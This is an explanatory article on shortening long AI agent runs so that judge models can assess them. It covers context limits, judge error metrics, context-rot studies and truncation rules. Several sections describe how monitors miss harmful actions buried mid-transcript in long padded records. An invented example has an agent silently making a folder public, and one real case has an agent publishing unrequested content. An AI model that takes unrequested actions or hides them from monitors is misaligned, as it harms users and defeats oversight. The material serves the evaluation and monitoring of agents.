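# Compressing and summarizing long agent runs for AI judges

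## Why long agent runs overflow a judge's context

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by operating software. It opens web pages, fills in forms or runs commands, and receives the software's output after each action. Developers want to know whether the agent did what the user asked, so they can compare agents and pick good runs as training data. They often give the record of the run to a second language model, the judge, which returns a verdict. Agents now work for hundreds of steps, and their records can be too long to fit in one call to the judge. Even records well below that limit can be too long for the judge to read reliably. Compression is any procedure that addresses these problems by dropping, selecting or rewriting parts of the record to shorten it.

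### What the record holds and what the judge decides

Researchers call the record of an agent's work a trajectory, or a run. It consists of steps, each of which is one action by the agent together with what the environment returned. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) write a trajectory as a sequence $(s_0, a_1, s_1, \ldots, a_T, s_T)$, where each $s$ is a screenshot and each $a$ is an action such as a click. The length $T$ ranges from a handful of steps for filling in a form to hundreds for work in several stages. Real logs usually contain more, such as the agent's written reasoning, the text of each page and the output of tools.

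In the simplest case, the judge decides only whether the run succeeded. Rosset and colleagues define success as whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and they judge it separately from how well the agent worked. An agent that finds the right product but is then blocked by a login wall can get full marks for its work even though the product never reached the cart. Many judges also use a rubric, a list of criteria that are checked separately. A rubric can miss side effects, which are consequential changes the task did not ask for, such as buying a warranty along with the product. Because nobody can list in advance every way a task might go wrong, Rosset and colleagues check for side effects in a separate pass over the run.

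Scripts can do some of this work by checking a database field or the contents of a file. They fail when a task has many acceptable results, such as a logo or a spreadsheet whose rows may come in any order. Human review is slow. *AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,373 judging tasks built from recordings of desktop work. The annotation vendor reported a little over three hours of review per recording.

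The median item in those recordings has 121 steps, the 90th percentile is 186 and the longest has 358. People made the recordings, so agents may take more or fewer steps for the same job. In coding work, where the record is mostly text, transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens (a token is a word piece, or its equivalent in image data).

Length matters because the step that decides whether a run succeeds can occur anywhere in it. In one 115-step AgentHorizon recording, the task is to make a logo with a triangle, but partway through a pentagon replaces the triangle. The recoloring and export then go exactly as requested. In a 195-step recording, the agent publishes unrequested changelog content, and Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the run as a success.

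### An invented run

A simple hypothetical run will serve as the example for each method. An agent has to file a project's invoices in the team's shared folder and enter the totals in a spreadsheet, which takes 150 steps. Each step adds 3,800 tokens to the record: 1,500 for the screenshot, 2,000 for the text of the page and 300 for the agent's reasoning and action. The whole run comes to 570,000 tokens.

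At step 62 the agent makes the folder public, although nobody asked it to. Only screenshots 62 and 63 show the change. The agent doesn't mention it in its reasoning, the action log records a click at a screen position, and the page text leaves out the sharing panel. The final screen looks correct, with every invoice in place and the right totals.

The correct verdict is failure. The evidence for that verdict takes up 3,000 tokens, about half of one percent of the run.

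### Which limits bind

The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can process in one call, and Anthropic's *Context windows* counts the model's own answer toward it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* therefore lists both a window of 1,050,000 tokens and a maximum input of 922,000, which leaves 128,000 for output. Anthropic's *Models overview* recommends Claude Opus 5.5 for most work and Claude Fable 5.2 for the most demanding, and both have windows of a million tokens according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*. A third-party site, AI Toolbox, lists 1,048,576 tokens for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Smaller windows remain common among cheaper and older models, and Mistral's *Known limitations* lists 128,000 to 256,000 tokens across the company's range.

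| Model | Context window (tokens) | Steps of 3,800 tokens that fit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,048,576 | 275 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 (922,000 for input) | 242 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,000,000 | 263 |
| Mistral Large 3, Mistral Medium 3.5 | 256,000 | 67 |
| Older Claude models | 200,000 | 52 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 128,000 | 33 |

Except for GPT-6 Astra, the last column leaves no room for the judge's instructions or its answer, so the true numbers are a little lower. The invented run fits the three largest windows with space to spare. A judge on a 200,000-token model could take about a third of it. At the same 3,800 tokens a step, a run as long as the median AgentHorizon item would need 460,000 tokens and one as long as the longest would need 1.36 million, more than any model in the table accepts. (The AgentHorizon records hold no page text, so they are lighter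 than that.)

Screenshots bring limits of their own. Anthropic's *Vision* sets the cost of an image by dividing it into blocks of 28 by 28 pixels and charging one token per block:

$$\text{tokens} = \lceil \text{width}/28 \rceil \times \lceil \text{height}/28 \rceil$$

A full-HD screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels therefore takes 69 × 39 = 2,691 tokens on recent Claude models. Older models first shrink it to 1456 by 819 pixels, which takes 1,560 tokens. Anthropic also caps a request at 600 images, or 100 for models with a 200,000-token window. Resolution determines which limit a run reaches first. At 2,691 tokens each, about 370 screenshots fill a million-token window before reaching the cap of 600. At 1,560 tokens each, 600 screenshots take 936,000 tokens, so the two limits almost coincide. On a model with a 200,000-token window, the invented run's image count alone exceeds the cap.

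A request can also be too large in bytes. Anthropic's limit is 128 MB, which for 150 screenshots leaves about 0.85 MB each after encoding. Uploading the images beforehand keeps the request small, but Anthropic warns that requests with many large images can still fail before they reach 600 images. Providers also handle context overflow differently. Mistral's platform rejects a request that exceeds the window. Recent Claude models accept a request whose input and permitted output together exceed the window, then stop generating once the window is full. A judge that reasons at length before answering could therefore be cut off before it gives a verdict.

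Price is another reason to shorten long runs. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra and doubles the rate for the whole request once the input passes 272,000 tokens. Reading the invented run in full would cost $11.40 in input for a single verdict. Cutting it to 270,000 tokens, about half its length, would reduce the cost to $2.70, about a quarter as much.

The remaining limit is the length up to which a model reads reliably, and it has no fixed value. Vendors give conflicting guidance on long inputs. Google Cloud's *Long context* advises developers to start by putting all the tokens into the window. Anthropic's *Kontextfenster mit 1 Mio. Tokens ist jetzt für Opus 4.6 und Sonnet*, the German version of a product announcement, goes further, saying that a long-running agent's complete trace now fits and that the engineering behind lossy summaries is no longer necessary.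 Yet Anthropic's technical documentation warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, an effect it calls context rot.

The announcement cites as evidence Claude Opus 4.6's score of 78.3% on MRCR v2, which tests whether a model can retrieve particular passages from a very long conversation. That was the best result among leading models at that length, but it is still more than 20 points short of a perfect score. The test also tells the model which passage to find, while a judge reading the invented run doesn't get that help because the goal never mentions folder permissions. Fitting the record into the window solves the capacity problem, but it is weak evidence that the judge will read the record well.

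### Compression loss and reading loss

Rosset and colleagues define a verifier, their word for a judge, as a function of a goal and a trajectory. To include compression, we can write the judge as $V(g, x)$, where $g$ is the goal and $x = c(t)$ is the input the judge receives, with $t$ the full trajectory and $c$ the compression. If $c$ changes nothing, the judge reads the whole run.

An ideal reader, one that notices everything in its input and draws the right conclusion, never gains from compression. Given the full record $t$, it could produce the compressed version $c(t)$ itself and judge that, so it can always do at least as well with $t$ as with $c(t)$.

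Real judges overlook things, and this is where compression can pay. Compression loss is the set of errors that arise because the decisive evidence is missing from the shortened input or distorted in it. Reading loss is the set of errors that arise although the evidence is there, because the judge overlooks or misreads it. With the full record, compression loss is zero. Writing $C$ for compression loss and $R$ for reading loss, a compression $c$ improves on the full record when

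$$R(\text{full}) - R(c) > C(c).$$

Compression can help a weaker judge and hurt a stronger one. In a hypothetical set of 100 failed runs, a judge that reads the full records misses 30 failures. Compression removes the evidence from 10 runs, and the judge accepts all 10. It misses only 9 of the other 90 because their records are now shorter, so its total misses fall from 30 to 19. A stronger judge that missed only 5 failures in the full records would now miss at least the 10 whose evidence is gone. A compression method that helped one judge, such as last year's model, therefore has to be tested again before it is used with another.

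Rosset and colleagues describe the same tension for screenshots. Passing too many makes the relevant evidence hard for the model to find, and passing only the last few risks leaving it out. People have reading loss too. In the same study, outside annotators first judged runs without seeing the verifier's reasoning. After seeing it, they changed 16.6% of their success-or-failure verdicts, nearly all from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues think the annotators had missed these failures at first. Some of the changes may reflect deference to a confident explanation, but their direction fits the researchers' interpretation.

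Compression can lose information even when a judge receives every step of a run. Lù and colleagues gave some of their models the whole run in one call, with one screenshot and one action per step. To keep the input to a reasonable length, they first shrank every screenshot to 512 by 332 pixels, and for open-weight models that could not handle longer contexts, they merged four consecutive frames into one mosaic. By Anthropic's formula, a 512-by-332 image uses 228 tokens, about a twelfth as many as a full-HD screenshot. Shrinking a full-HD screenshot to that size would reduce a letter 12 pixels high to three or four pixels, so a small label reading "public" might no longer be legible.

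Other errors arise when a judge finds the evidence and reads it correctly but applies a different standard from the person who labeled the run. Rosset and colleagues used their own guidelines to re-examine 30 runs that experts had marked as successful for AgentRewardBench, an earlier benchmark of web-agent judging, and counted 8 as failures. Changing $c$ cannot fix these disagreements, but they still count toward the error rate.

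### Measuring a judge

A judge's false positive rate is the share of failed runs that it accepts, and its false negative rate is the share of successful runs that it rejects. Neither rate means much alone. The judge of the WebVoyager benchmark reads a run's screenshots and the agent's final answer. When Rosset and colleagues moved it from GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5.2, its false positive rate on 140 runs fell from 45% to 10%, but its false negative rate rose from 24% to 44%. Accuracy rose only from 67% to 70%, so the upgrade mostly made the judge stricter.

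Balanced accuracy is the mean of a judge's accuracy on successful runs and its accuracy on failed runs. In a set where 90 of 100 runs failed, a judge that rejects everything has a plain accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of 50%. Two judges with similar balanced accuracy can still make different kinds of errors. On the harder part of AgentHorizon, two models that received the whole run in one call had nearly equal balanced accuracy, 77.6% for Qwen 3.6 27B and 77.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Qwen accepted 93.8% of the successful runs and rejected 61.5% of the failed ones, while Gemini accepted 70.0% and rejected 84.7%. This difference matters when a judge filters training data, because Qwen would let through more failed runs and Gemini would discard more successful ones.

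Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters after subtracting what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share to expect if each rater kept its own rate of yes and no but answered at random. Chance level is 0 and perfect agreement is 1. The judge that rejects everything scores 0. A realistic ceiling lies well below 1, because people disagree as well: on 106 web runs Rosset and colleagues found a kappa of 0.53 to 0.57 between human annotators, and their own verifier reached 0.58 against the human labels.

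Other judges look for harmful actions, and for them "positive" means the judge found harm. Their false positive rate is the share of clean runs they flag, and their false negative rate is the share of harmful runs they miss. The same oversight therefore has a different name depending on what the judge looks for, as the invented run shows.

| What the judge does | Name in task judging | Name in a search for harmful actions |
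|---|---|---|
| Overlooks the public folder and passes the run | False positive | False negative |
| Objects to a run with nothing wrong in it | False negative | False positive |

The direction of the judge's error also depends on what the compression drops. Dropping the two screenshots of the public folder makes a task judge too lenient. If the compression drops the screen that confirms a booking, the judge may reject a run that succeeded, so a fair test of any compression method reports both false acceptance and false rejection rates.

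### The families of compression

Most of the methods feed a direct judge, which receives one fixed input and answers in one call. The last method in this list lets the judge choose what to open.

- Fixed rules cut the record by position or size, for example by keeping only the final steps.
- Screenshot selection keeps the images that look relevant to the task and drops the others.
- Captioning replaces screenshots with text descriptions.
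- Staged summarizing condenses the run piece by piece and gives the judge the result.
- Segment judging asks for a verdict on each stretch of the run and then combines the verdicts.
- Tool-using judges leave the record in storage and open, search and filter it over several calls.

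## How accuracy falls when a judge reads the whole transcript

The baseline for every compression method is a judge that reads the full transcript. Some evaluators already do this. For example, the judge in *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, reads an entire run in one request. A shorter input could recover at most what such a judge overlooks in a long run.

Long runs could be harder for a judge to read for three reasons: there are more tokens to process, whatever they contain; the decisive step can be further from both ends of the input; and the evidence can be spread across several distant steps, none of which looks wrong alone. Compression that drops steps that seem irrelevant shortens the input and moves the decisive step closer to one end, but it can also remove a step that matters only in combination with another. Most experiments vary at least two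 of these factors at once.

### From "lost in the middle" to context rot

Researchers noticed the effect of position first. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues gave language models a question and a stack of documents, one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. The models did best when it was near the beginning or the end and worse when it was in the middle. Those models are long out of date and their inputs were short by current standards, so the size of the effect is mainly of historical interest. But the study still shows that a model can fail to use a passage in its context window.

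Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) isolated the effect of length more carefully by testing 18 models on tasks that stayed the same while the input grew. Chroma works on retrieval for AI applications, so it has an interest in the result. In the main test, the researchers hid a sentence in a long text and asked a question about it, using eight text lengths and eleven positions for the sentence. Accuracy fell as the text grew, and it fell faster when the question and the hidden sentence were less similar in meaning, even though the better models could answer those same questions when the text was short.

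Judging an agent often resembles that harder condition. In the invented run, for example, the goal never mentions folder permissions. Chroma also added distractors, sentences on the same topic as the answer that don't quite answer the question. One distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. Agent records probably contain many natural distractors, since a failed attempt to save a form can look much like the successful one.

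Position mattered less than the older work would suggest. Chroma found no notable difference in accuracy across the eleven positions in the hidden-sentence test. In another test, the models had to copy out a long series of one repeated word with a single odd word in it, and they placed the odd word correctly most often when it came early. So the effect of position seems to depend on the task. Models also did better when the researchers shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text than when they left them in logical order, and Chroma has no firm explanation for this. An agent's transcript has a logical order, so tests with shuffled filler may overstate how accurate a judge would be on one.

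The Chroma test closest to judging used 306 questions about chat histories that averaged about 113,000 tokens. The researchers also prepared a focused version of each history, about 300 tokens long, with only the parts relevant to the question. Every model did better on the focused version. Reasoning before answering raised scores on both versions, but a gap between them remained.

The focused version is in effect a perfect compression, since it keeps almost everything relevant and little else. The researchers built it from labels marking the relevant passages, which a real compressor would have to find without labels, so the accuracy gap between the focused and full versions is roughly the most that compression could gain in this test. Part of the gap arose because Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 tended to abstain when unsure. In one case, Sonnet 4 answered that the chat history gave no dates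 for two events, although it did.

Irrelevant text might lower performance because it contains distractors, or only because it makes the input longer. A set of online notes, also titled *Context Rot*, describes a 2025 experiment by Du and colleagues that tried to separate the two. Performance reportedly fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information perfectly, and it still fell when whitespace replaced the irrelevant tokens. This account is second-hand and the range is very wide, but if it is right, length alone lowers performance somewhat.

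More recently, in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran four open-weight models as search agents on three sets of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply as the context grew, and the models gave up or offered wrong answers that they had marked as uncertain, long before the window was full. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty must explain some of this. To separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, the researchers had a model label each step as progress or struggle. Among GLM-4.7's runs of similar length, these failures generally became more common as the share of fruitless steps rose. They also became more common with length when the share of fruitless steps was similar.

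Telling the models to keep searching barely helped. GLM-4.7's rate of such failures on the BrowseComp benchmark went from 58.2% to 57.8%. Summarizing the accumulated record whenever it passed a set length raised accuracy from 33.8% to 49.0%, though the agent also made more than twice as many tool calls. These results suggest that telling a model to try harder does little when its context is cluttered, but the figures don't transfer directly to judges, which don't write the records they read.

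### One labeled action in a long transcript

In *Classifier Context Rot*, a preprint from May 2026, Martin and Roger tested judges that screen the transcripts of coding agents for harmful actions. A miss in this test is a false negative. They started with transcripts in which they knew which action was harmful, then added harmless transcript around it. The evidence and the right answer stay the same at every length, so when a judge catches the action in the short version but misses it in the long one, the difference is reading loss.

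Researchers built two kinds of test. In one, they inserted an obviously harmful action into a clean coding transcript. In the other, they took a transcript from MonitorBench, a set of coding sessions with subtler harmful actions, and added clean transcripts before it, or both before and after it. With 800,000 tokens of harmless activity in front, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the MonitorBench actions 2 to 30 times more often than in the original transcripts. None of the three caught all the obvious actions in the longer transcripts.

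A miss rate can't exceed 100%, so a judge whose misses rose thirtyfold must have missed at most about 3% of the actions in the original transcripts, and one that started at 20% could show at most a fivefold rise. Only judges that do very well on short transcripts can show the largest multiples, so these multiples are a poor way to rank models. Their range does show that accuracy on short transcripts doesn't reliably predict accuracy on long ones. Earlier monitoring benchmarks rarely included transcripts longer than 100,000 tokens, so their scores probably overstate how well the same judges would do on long coding sessions.

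Position had a clear effect here. Judges missed the labeled action most often when it was in the middle of the transcript, especially when they answered without extended reasoning. Adding 500,000 tokens before a MonitorBench transcript and 100,000 after it reduced detection to 5% for a model without extended reasoning. Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning also caught fewer actions, but its detection rate fell much less. One plausible reason these results differ from Chroma's is that Chroma's question specified what to find, whereas these judges had only a list of kinds of harm.

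In the invented run, the change to the folder comes after about 230,000 tokens and before another 330,000 or so, which puts the change in the difficult region. The comparison is loose because Martin and Roger worked with coding transcripts, whereas the evidence in the invented run is in two screenshots.

More reasoning usually raised the detection rate, with two exceptions. Opus 4.6 didn't use a larger reasoning budget, so raising the limit couldn't help. GPT-5.4 gained nothing from a larger budget on the MonitorBench transcripts with padding at the start.

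Three features of the experiment limit how far its results generalize. Martin and Roger adjusted the prompt for each model until the model flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts, so comparisons between transcript lengths for one model are more trustworthy than comparisons between models. They also padded the transcripts with material from other sessions. In a real run, the earlier steps belong to the same project and might explain the harmful action or camouflage it, so the loss of accuracy could be smaller or larger. Finally, each harmful action occupied a short stretch of the transcript, so the experiment didn't test evidence spread over many steps.

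They also didn't measure the false positive rate precisely. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, shows that a detection rate can be misleading without one. He planted faults in runs from a simulated support desk and gave a 14-billion-parameter judge only the customer's request and the final reply. For four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, the judge flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs. It couldn't have detected these faults, because it saw the same text for the faulty runs as for the clean ones, and it flagged both equally often. Mohammadi recommends reporting the flag rate on faulty runs minus the flag rate on the clean runs they came from.

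The 2% limit partly protects Martin and Roger's results from this problem. If the limit holds at every length, a detection rate of 5% means the judge flagged harmful transcripts only 3 to 5 percentage points more often than clean ones, which is close to useless. But a very long clean transcript gives the judge more chances to raise a false alarm, so the false positive rate may rise with length. Or the judge may flag all transcripts less often as they get longer, in which case part of the decline is a shift in its threshold that a different prompt could reverse. Measuring flag rates on clean transcripts padded to the same length would show which of these happens.

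### Reminders, repeated reading and training

When Martin and Roger cut a transcript off right after an obvious harmful action, the models could identify the action. So they were capable of it, but the long input made it harder. Martin and Roger tried three remedies that keep the full transcript.

The fix that uses the least compute is to insert a reminder after every tool call telling the judge to look for harmful actions. A 20-token reminder after each of the invented run's 150 steps would add only 3,000 tokens. Reminders helped with the obvious actions, but not with the subtler MonitorBench actions when there were 300,000 tokens of padding on each side, roughly as in the invented run. A reminder puts the instruction closer to the evidence, which may be enough when the action is plainly wrong on sight, but it doesn't gather the context needed to see why a subtle action is wrong.

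The judge can also read the transcript many times as it grows. Martin and Roger cut the transcript at each action, gave the judge everything up to that point, and then tried doing this at only some of the actions to save calls. Detection improved as the readings became more frequent, because the harmful action was then more likely to be recent in at least one of them. This turns the position effect to the judge's advantage, but every reading starts again from the first step. With $n$ steps of $L$ tokens each, reading after every step costs

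$$L \cdot \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens. For the invented run that comes to 43 million tokens, about 75 times the cost of a single reading. Reading after every tenth step takes 4.6 million, or eight times as much. At GPT-6 Astra's listed prices, and without any discount for repeated input, that is about $81 in place of $11.40. The reading that ends at step 70 would have the public folder seven or eight steps from its end.

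False alarms accumulate as well. If each reading of a clean run had a 2% chance of a false alarm and the readings were independent, 15 readings would flag 26% of clean runs. The readings overlap heavily, so the true figure should be lower, but a threshold set for one reading is too loose for 15. The method also suits searching for harmful actions better than judging success, because one flag at any point is enough to report harm, while a half-finished task hasn't yet succeeded or failed.

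The last remedy Martin and Roger tried was fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on monitoring tasks with contexts of 65,000 tokens. One training set used real transcripts with short synthetic harmful actions inserted, and the same prompt as the test. Performance improved a lot on the very similar test with obvious actions, but the gain on padded MonitorBench transcripts wasn't statistically significant. The other set used generated business records, such as spending logs, with a policy stating which entries needed approval. Training on it helped slightly with the obvious actions but made the model worse on MonitorBench, and more varied logs didn't help. The researchers take the first result as evidence that the models have unused ability at this task, though they think the training mostly taught the model to notice commands that look out of place. That would help little with the invented run, where sharing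 a folder is an ordinary click.

### Evidence spread over several turns

A judge can catch some failures only by comparing separate steps, rather than by spotting one bad action. For example, an agent might quote a price that was right when it looked it up but wrong by the time it placed the order.

Chroma's results on questions about chat histories suggest that some types of question may be harder than others regardless of length. Without reasoning, models did best on questions about updated facts, worse on questions that draw on several sessions, and worst on questions about time. The order was the same for the 300-token versions of the histories, where length can't be the cause. With reasoning switched on, models did second best on the questions about time.

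Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied the problem in a working product, an agent that takes food and drink orders over five to nine customer turns. People reviewed the transcripts in full, and the researchers compared the defects they confirmed with those that the product's built-in judge caught. In one batch the system caught 2 of 9 recurring problems. In another it raised no failure in 100 conversations, in which reviewers had confirmed 23 defects. They rated how well the judge catches each kind of defect in words only:

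| Example of a defect | What the judge must compare | How often caught |
|---|---|---|
| Reply in the wrong language | One turn | Medium |
| Wrong price or total | One turn, checked against the cart data | Low |
| Wrong cart contents | Several turns | Low |
| Order confirmation bypassed or stuck | Several turns | Very low |
| Agent stays in escalation after "never mind" | The whole session | Almost never |

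Most of this apparent steep decline as evidence spreads out comes from how the scoring was set up. The judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalization, though it could also write a free-text note about a suspected bug. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote 125 such notes, and 114 of them described problems with order confirmation or the cart, which are the kinds that span several turns. The judge scored 113 of these under brand voice because no category fit better. The pass/fail software then ignored the scores and notes, and failed a conversation only for a crash, a missing reply or a broken hard-coded check.

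So the judge often noticed cross-turn problems in these short conversations, but the system lost them afterward, as Zhang and colleagues say themselves. Their study is good evidence that an accurate observation can fail to reach the verdict, but weak evidence about how well judges read transcripts. Compressing the transcript wouldn't fix a rubric that has no place for the defect.

In the same study, two human annotators independently labeled 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output. One flagged 15 as defective and the other flagged 9, with 8 in common. Seven of the eight disagreements were real defects that one annotator caught and the other missed, so even a careful reader can evidently overlook a defect in a nine-turn conversation.

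*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) provides a cleaner test of whether judges can relate distant passages. The judges monitor a service shared by many customers and must decide whether a reply depended on another customer's data. One transcript isn't enough to determine that, so each judge receives two runs of the same request, made under different conditions, and is told to approve if the stated value is the same in both and block if it differs. The value appears at the midpoint of each run, with unrelated tool calls before and after. Longer runs lengthen the input and move the two values further apart, but the comparison stays trivial.

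As Xu lengthened the runs from 2 turns to 64, average accuracy across seven models declined smoothly, but no single model followed that pattern. Mistral Small 3.2 24B and Qwen 2.5 72B lost up to 39 percentage points, going from near-perfect to barely better than chance. The other five stayed flat or improved by up to 9 points. Scores on short runs did not predict which models' accuracy would drop sharply.

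The five stable models are the clearest evidence here that accuracy doesn't have to fall as transcripts get longer. But the task was unusually easy in one respect, because the rule told the judge exactly what to compare. At 16 turns the models averaged 86.3% balanced accuracy with the rule and 55.9% without it. Xu's runs are also synthetic, most of the models are older than the ones Martin and Roger tested, and the 40-token answer limit kept the judge from writing out its reasoning before the verdict. A judge that becomes much less accurate under that limit might stay accurate if it could write down the two values first.

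In Xu's control condition, judges that received only one of the two runs scored between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length, because nothing in their input distinguished the cases. Accuracy that doesn't change with length can therefore mean either that the judge reads reliably or that it was guessing from the start.

### Task success in short and long runs

All these experiments test whether a judge finds something specific. To decide whether a run succeeded, a judge must also work out what the task required and whether the agent met each requirement.

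On short runs, judges that see nearly everything do fairly well. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 smartphone runs with human verdicts for *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*. Their simplest judge received the task, the list of actions and up to 48 evenly spaced screenshots. Only 12 runs had more than 48 screenshots, so the judge saw every screen in almost all of them, though at reduced resolution. Its accuracy ranged from 84.9% with GLM-4.6V to 90.9% with Gemini 3 Flash. Pairs of human annotators agreed on 88.4% of runs before discussing their differences, so the better judges matched the final labels about as often as the annotators matched each other.

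Even these runs were long enough for the position of evidence to affect the judges. Wang and colleagues examined 48 runs that at least four of five other judge designs misjudged when built on GPT-5-mini. The most common cause, in 12 runs, was that the judges relied too heavily on the last screenshot and missed evidence in the middle that the agent had completed the task. Only one of the five designs was limited to the final screen, so at least three designs that received something from earlier steps must have made this mistake in each of those 12 runs.

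The two direct judges described earlier scored just under 78% balanced accuracy on the harder part of AgentHorizon, whose median recording has 121 steps. The tasks, labels and models also changed from the phone runs, so the difference in accuracy isn't necessarily an effect of length.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, quote an analysis that does break down success judgments by length. It uses the public verdicts from AgentRewardBench and divides the runs into three groups by length. The figures are the share of successful runs that each judge accepted:

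| Judge | Shortest third | Longest third |
|---|---:|---:|
| AER | 84.0% | 18.2% |
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.6% | 47.7% |

GPT-4o rejected 12% of the successful short runs and 64% of the successful long ones. There are good reasons to doubt that length explains the whole drop in accuracy. The judges worked mainly from the final state of the browser, sometimes with the agent's thoughts and actions, so in long runs the decisive evidence may often have been missing from their input, which would make part of the drop compression loss. The longest group also includes runs that hit a step limit, and tasks that take many steps differ from tasks that take few. Ameur and colleagues didn't rerun the analysis and don't claim that length caused the drop. They have designed an experiment to test the effect of length but haven't run it. They also give no matching figures for failed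 runs, so balanced accuracy by length is unknown.

Finding the faulty step in a failed run also gets harder as runs get longer. *DeFA* (2026) presents a method that does this over several model calls. On the Who&When benchmark, the method identified the exact step in 45.8% of runs with 11 to 32 steps, but in only 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130. Some of this decline would appear even if the judge read every step equally well, because longer runs have more wrong steps to choose from. A random guess would be right 3% to 9% of the time in the shorter group and 1% to 3% in the longer one. A judge can also correctly reject a run without knowing where it went wrong.

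Errors that vary with length distort comparisons between agents. Suppose two agents each succeed on half their tasks, but one produces short runs and the other long ones. A judge that rejects every failure and accepts successes at the GPT-4o rates in the table would report a success rate of 44% for the first agent and 18% for the second.

Evaluators sometimes correct such figures with error rates measured once on a labeled sample. Ameur and colleagues derive the error that remains. Let $\theta$ be the agent's true success rate, $s$ the share of successes the judge accepts and $t$ the share of failures it rejects. With the subscript 0 for the labeled sample and $a$ for the agent's own runs, the corrected success rate is off by

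$$B_a = \frac{\theta(s_a - s_0) + (1-\theta)(t_0 - t_a)}{s_0 + t_0 - 1}$$

If the labeled sample contains equal numbers of short and long successes, $s_0$ is 62.4%, and the correction moves the two agents to 71% and 29%. This makes the comparison worse, widening the gap between them from 26 points to 42, because $s_0$ is an average that fits neither agent.

Ameur and colleagues recommend having people label a random sample of each agent's runs and using those labels to correct the judge's verdicts. In their simulation of four agents, the single correction never recovered the true ranking in 250 attempts, while estimates based on random human checks had a bias below 0.3 percentage points. Sorting the same sample by run length before deciding whether to shorten transcripts would show whether a particular judge is less accurate on long ones.

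## Cutting the transcript down by fixed rules

Fixed rules shorten a run by cutting it by position or length, without using a model to decide which parts matter. They take almost no compute, cut the same run the same way every time, and can't add a false statement to the record as a model-written summary can. But they ignore what each step contains, so whether the decisive evidence survives depends on where it falls and how much space it takes up.

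The table shows what the common rules do to the invented run when the judge has a 200,000-token window. Only screenshots 62 and 63 show that the agent made the folder public.

| Rule | What the judge receives | Tokens | Evidence of the public folder |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Keep the last steps, or drop the oldest until the rest fits | Steps 99 to 150 | 197,600 | Lost |
| Keep both ends | Steps 1 to 26 and 125 to 150 | 197,600 | Lost |
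| Keep every third step from a random start | 50 steps | 190,000 | One screenshot, 67% of the time |
| Keep every fifth step from a random start | 30 steps | 114,000 | One screenshot, 40% of the time |
| Mask all but the last ten tool outputs | All reasoning and actions, outputs of steps 141 to 150 | 80,000 | The click survives but not its effect |
| Remove repeated page text | All screenshots, reasoning and actions | at least 270,000 | Kept, but the input doesn't fit |
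| Cap every step at 1,333 tokens | All 150 steps, shortened | 199,950 | Kept only if the screenshot shrinks to fit |

### Keeping the end of the run, or both ends

Keeping the last N steps preserves the final state, which is enough for a task like submitting a form, when the last screen shows the confirmation. But the judge misses any early error that the final screens don't show. The judge would need the last 88 steps, or 334,400 tokens, to see screenshot 63 in the invented run. WebVoyager's judge applies the same rule to screenshots alone.

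A judge is sometimes more accurate when it sees only the final screen than when it sees the full record. *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation* (2026) presents a judge for phone agents that works out the consequences of each step before giving a verdict. With the model Qwen2.5VL, a stripped-down version that saw only the last screenshot reached 82.2% accuracy, against 58.1% for a version that received all the raw screenshots and actions. The full method beat both. This older model evidently made more errors when it read a cluttered record than when it was missing nearly all of the record, but a stronger model could easily reverse that result.

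Dropping the oldest steps until the rest fits is the same rule with a budget in tokens, so one very long log near the end can push out dozens of earlier steps. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule with a budget of 8,192 tokens. Its method, SOAP, looks for the step that caused a failure, without training on runs in which people have marked that step. To score a step, SOAP gives a language model the task description and the run up to that step, then computes an error score from the model's internal activations. If the input is too long, SOAP drops the oldest steps one at a time, but never the task description or the step it is scoring.

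SOAP does this for every step in turn, so the rule never hides a step completely, but it does hide the connection between distant steps. A late step often looks worse than the mistake that caused it, as when one wrong tool argument leads to a string of failed retries. SOAP therefore passes part of each late step's score back to the earlier steps that the model attended to while reading it. A dropped step gets no attention, so it can't receive any of that score. At 3,800 tokens a step, the budget would hold two steps of the invented run, so the score could move back by one step at most.

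With Qwen3.5-9B, passing blame back raised SOAP's accuracy at naming the exact step from 39.2% to 47.6% on runs of at most ten turns, but only from 33.3% to 34.5% on runs averaging 52 turns. Dropping steps may be part of the reason the gain was smaller on long runs, though there were only 58 of these, half of them for testing. Their decisive error comes at about turn 16 on average, well within the part that an oldest-first cut removes. A judge may still see the consequences at the end, which would be enough to reject the run but not to explain what went wrong.

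Keeping the beginning and end of the transcript preserves the setup and the outcome but removes the middle, which is steps 27 to 124 in the invented run. Martin and Roger found that judges given the full record tend to overlook the middle anyway, so they would have missed some of what the cut removes even without it. But a judge that never receives the middle cannot catch any errors there.

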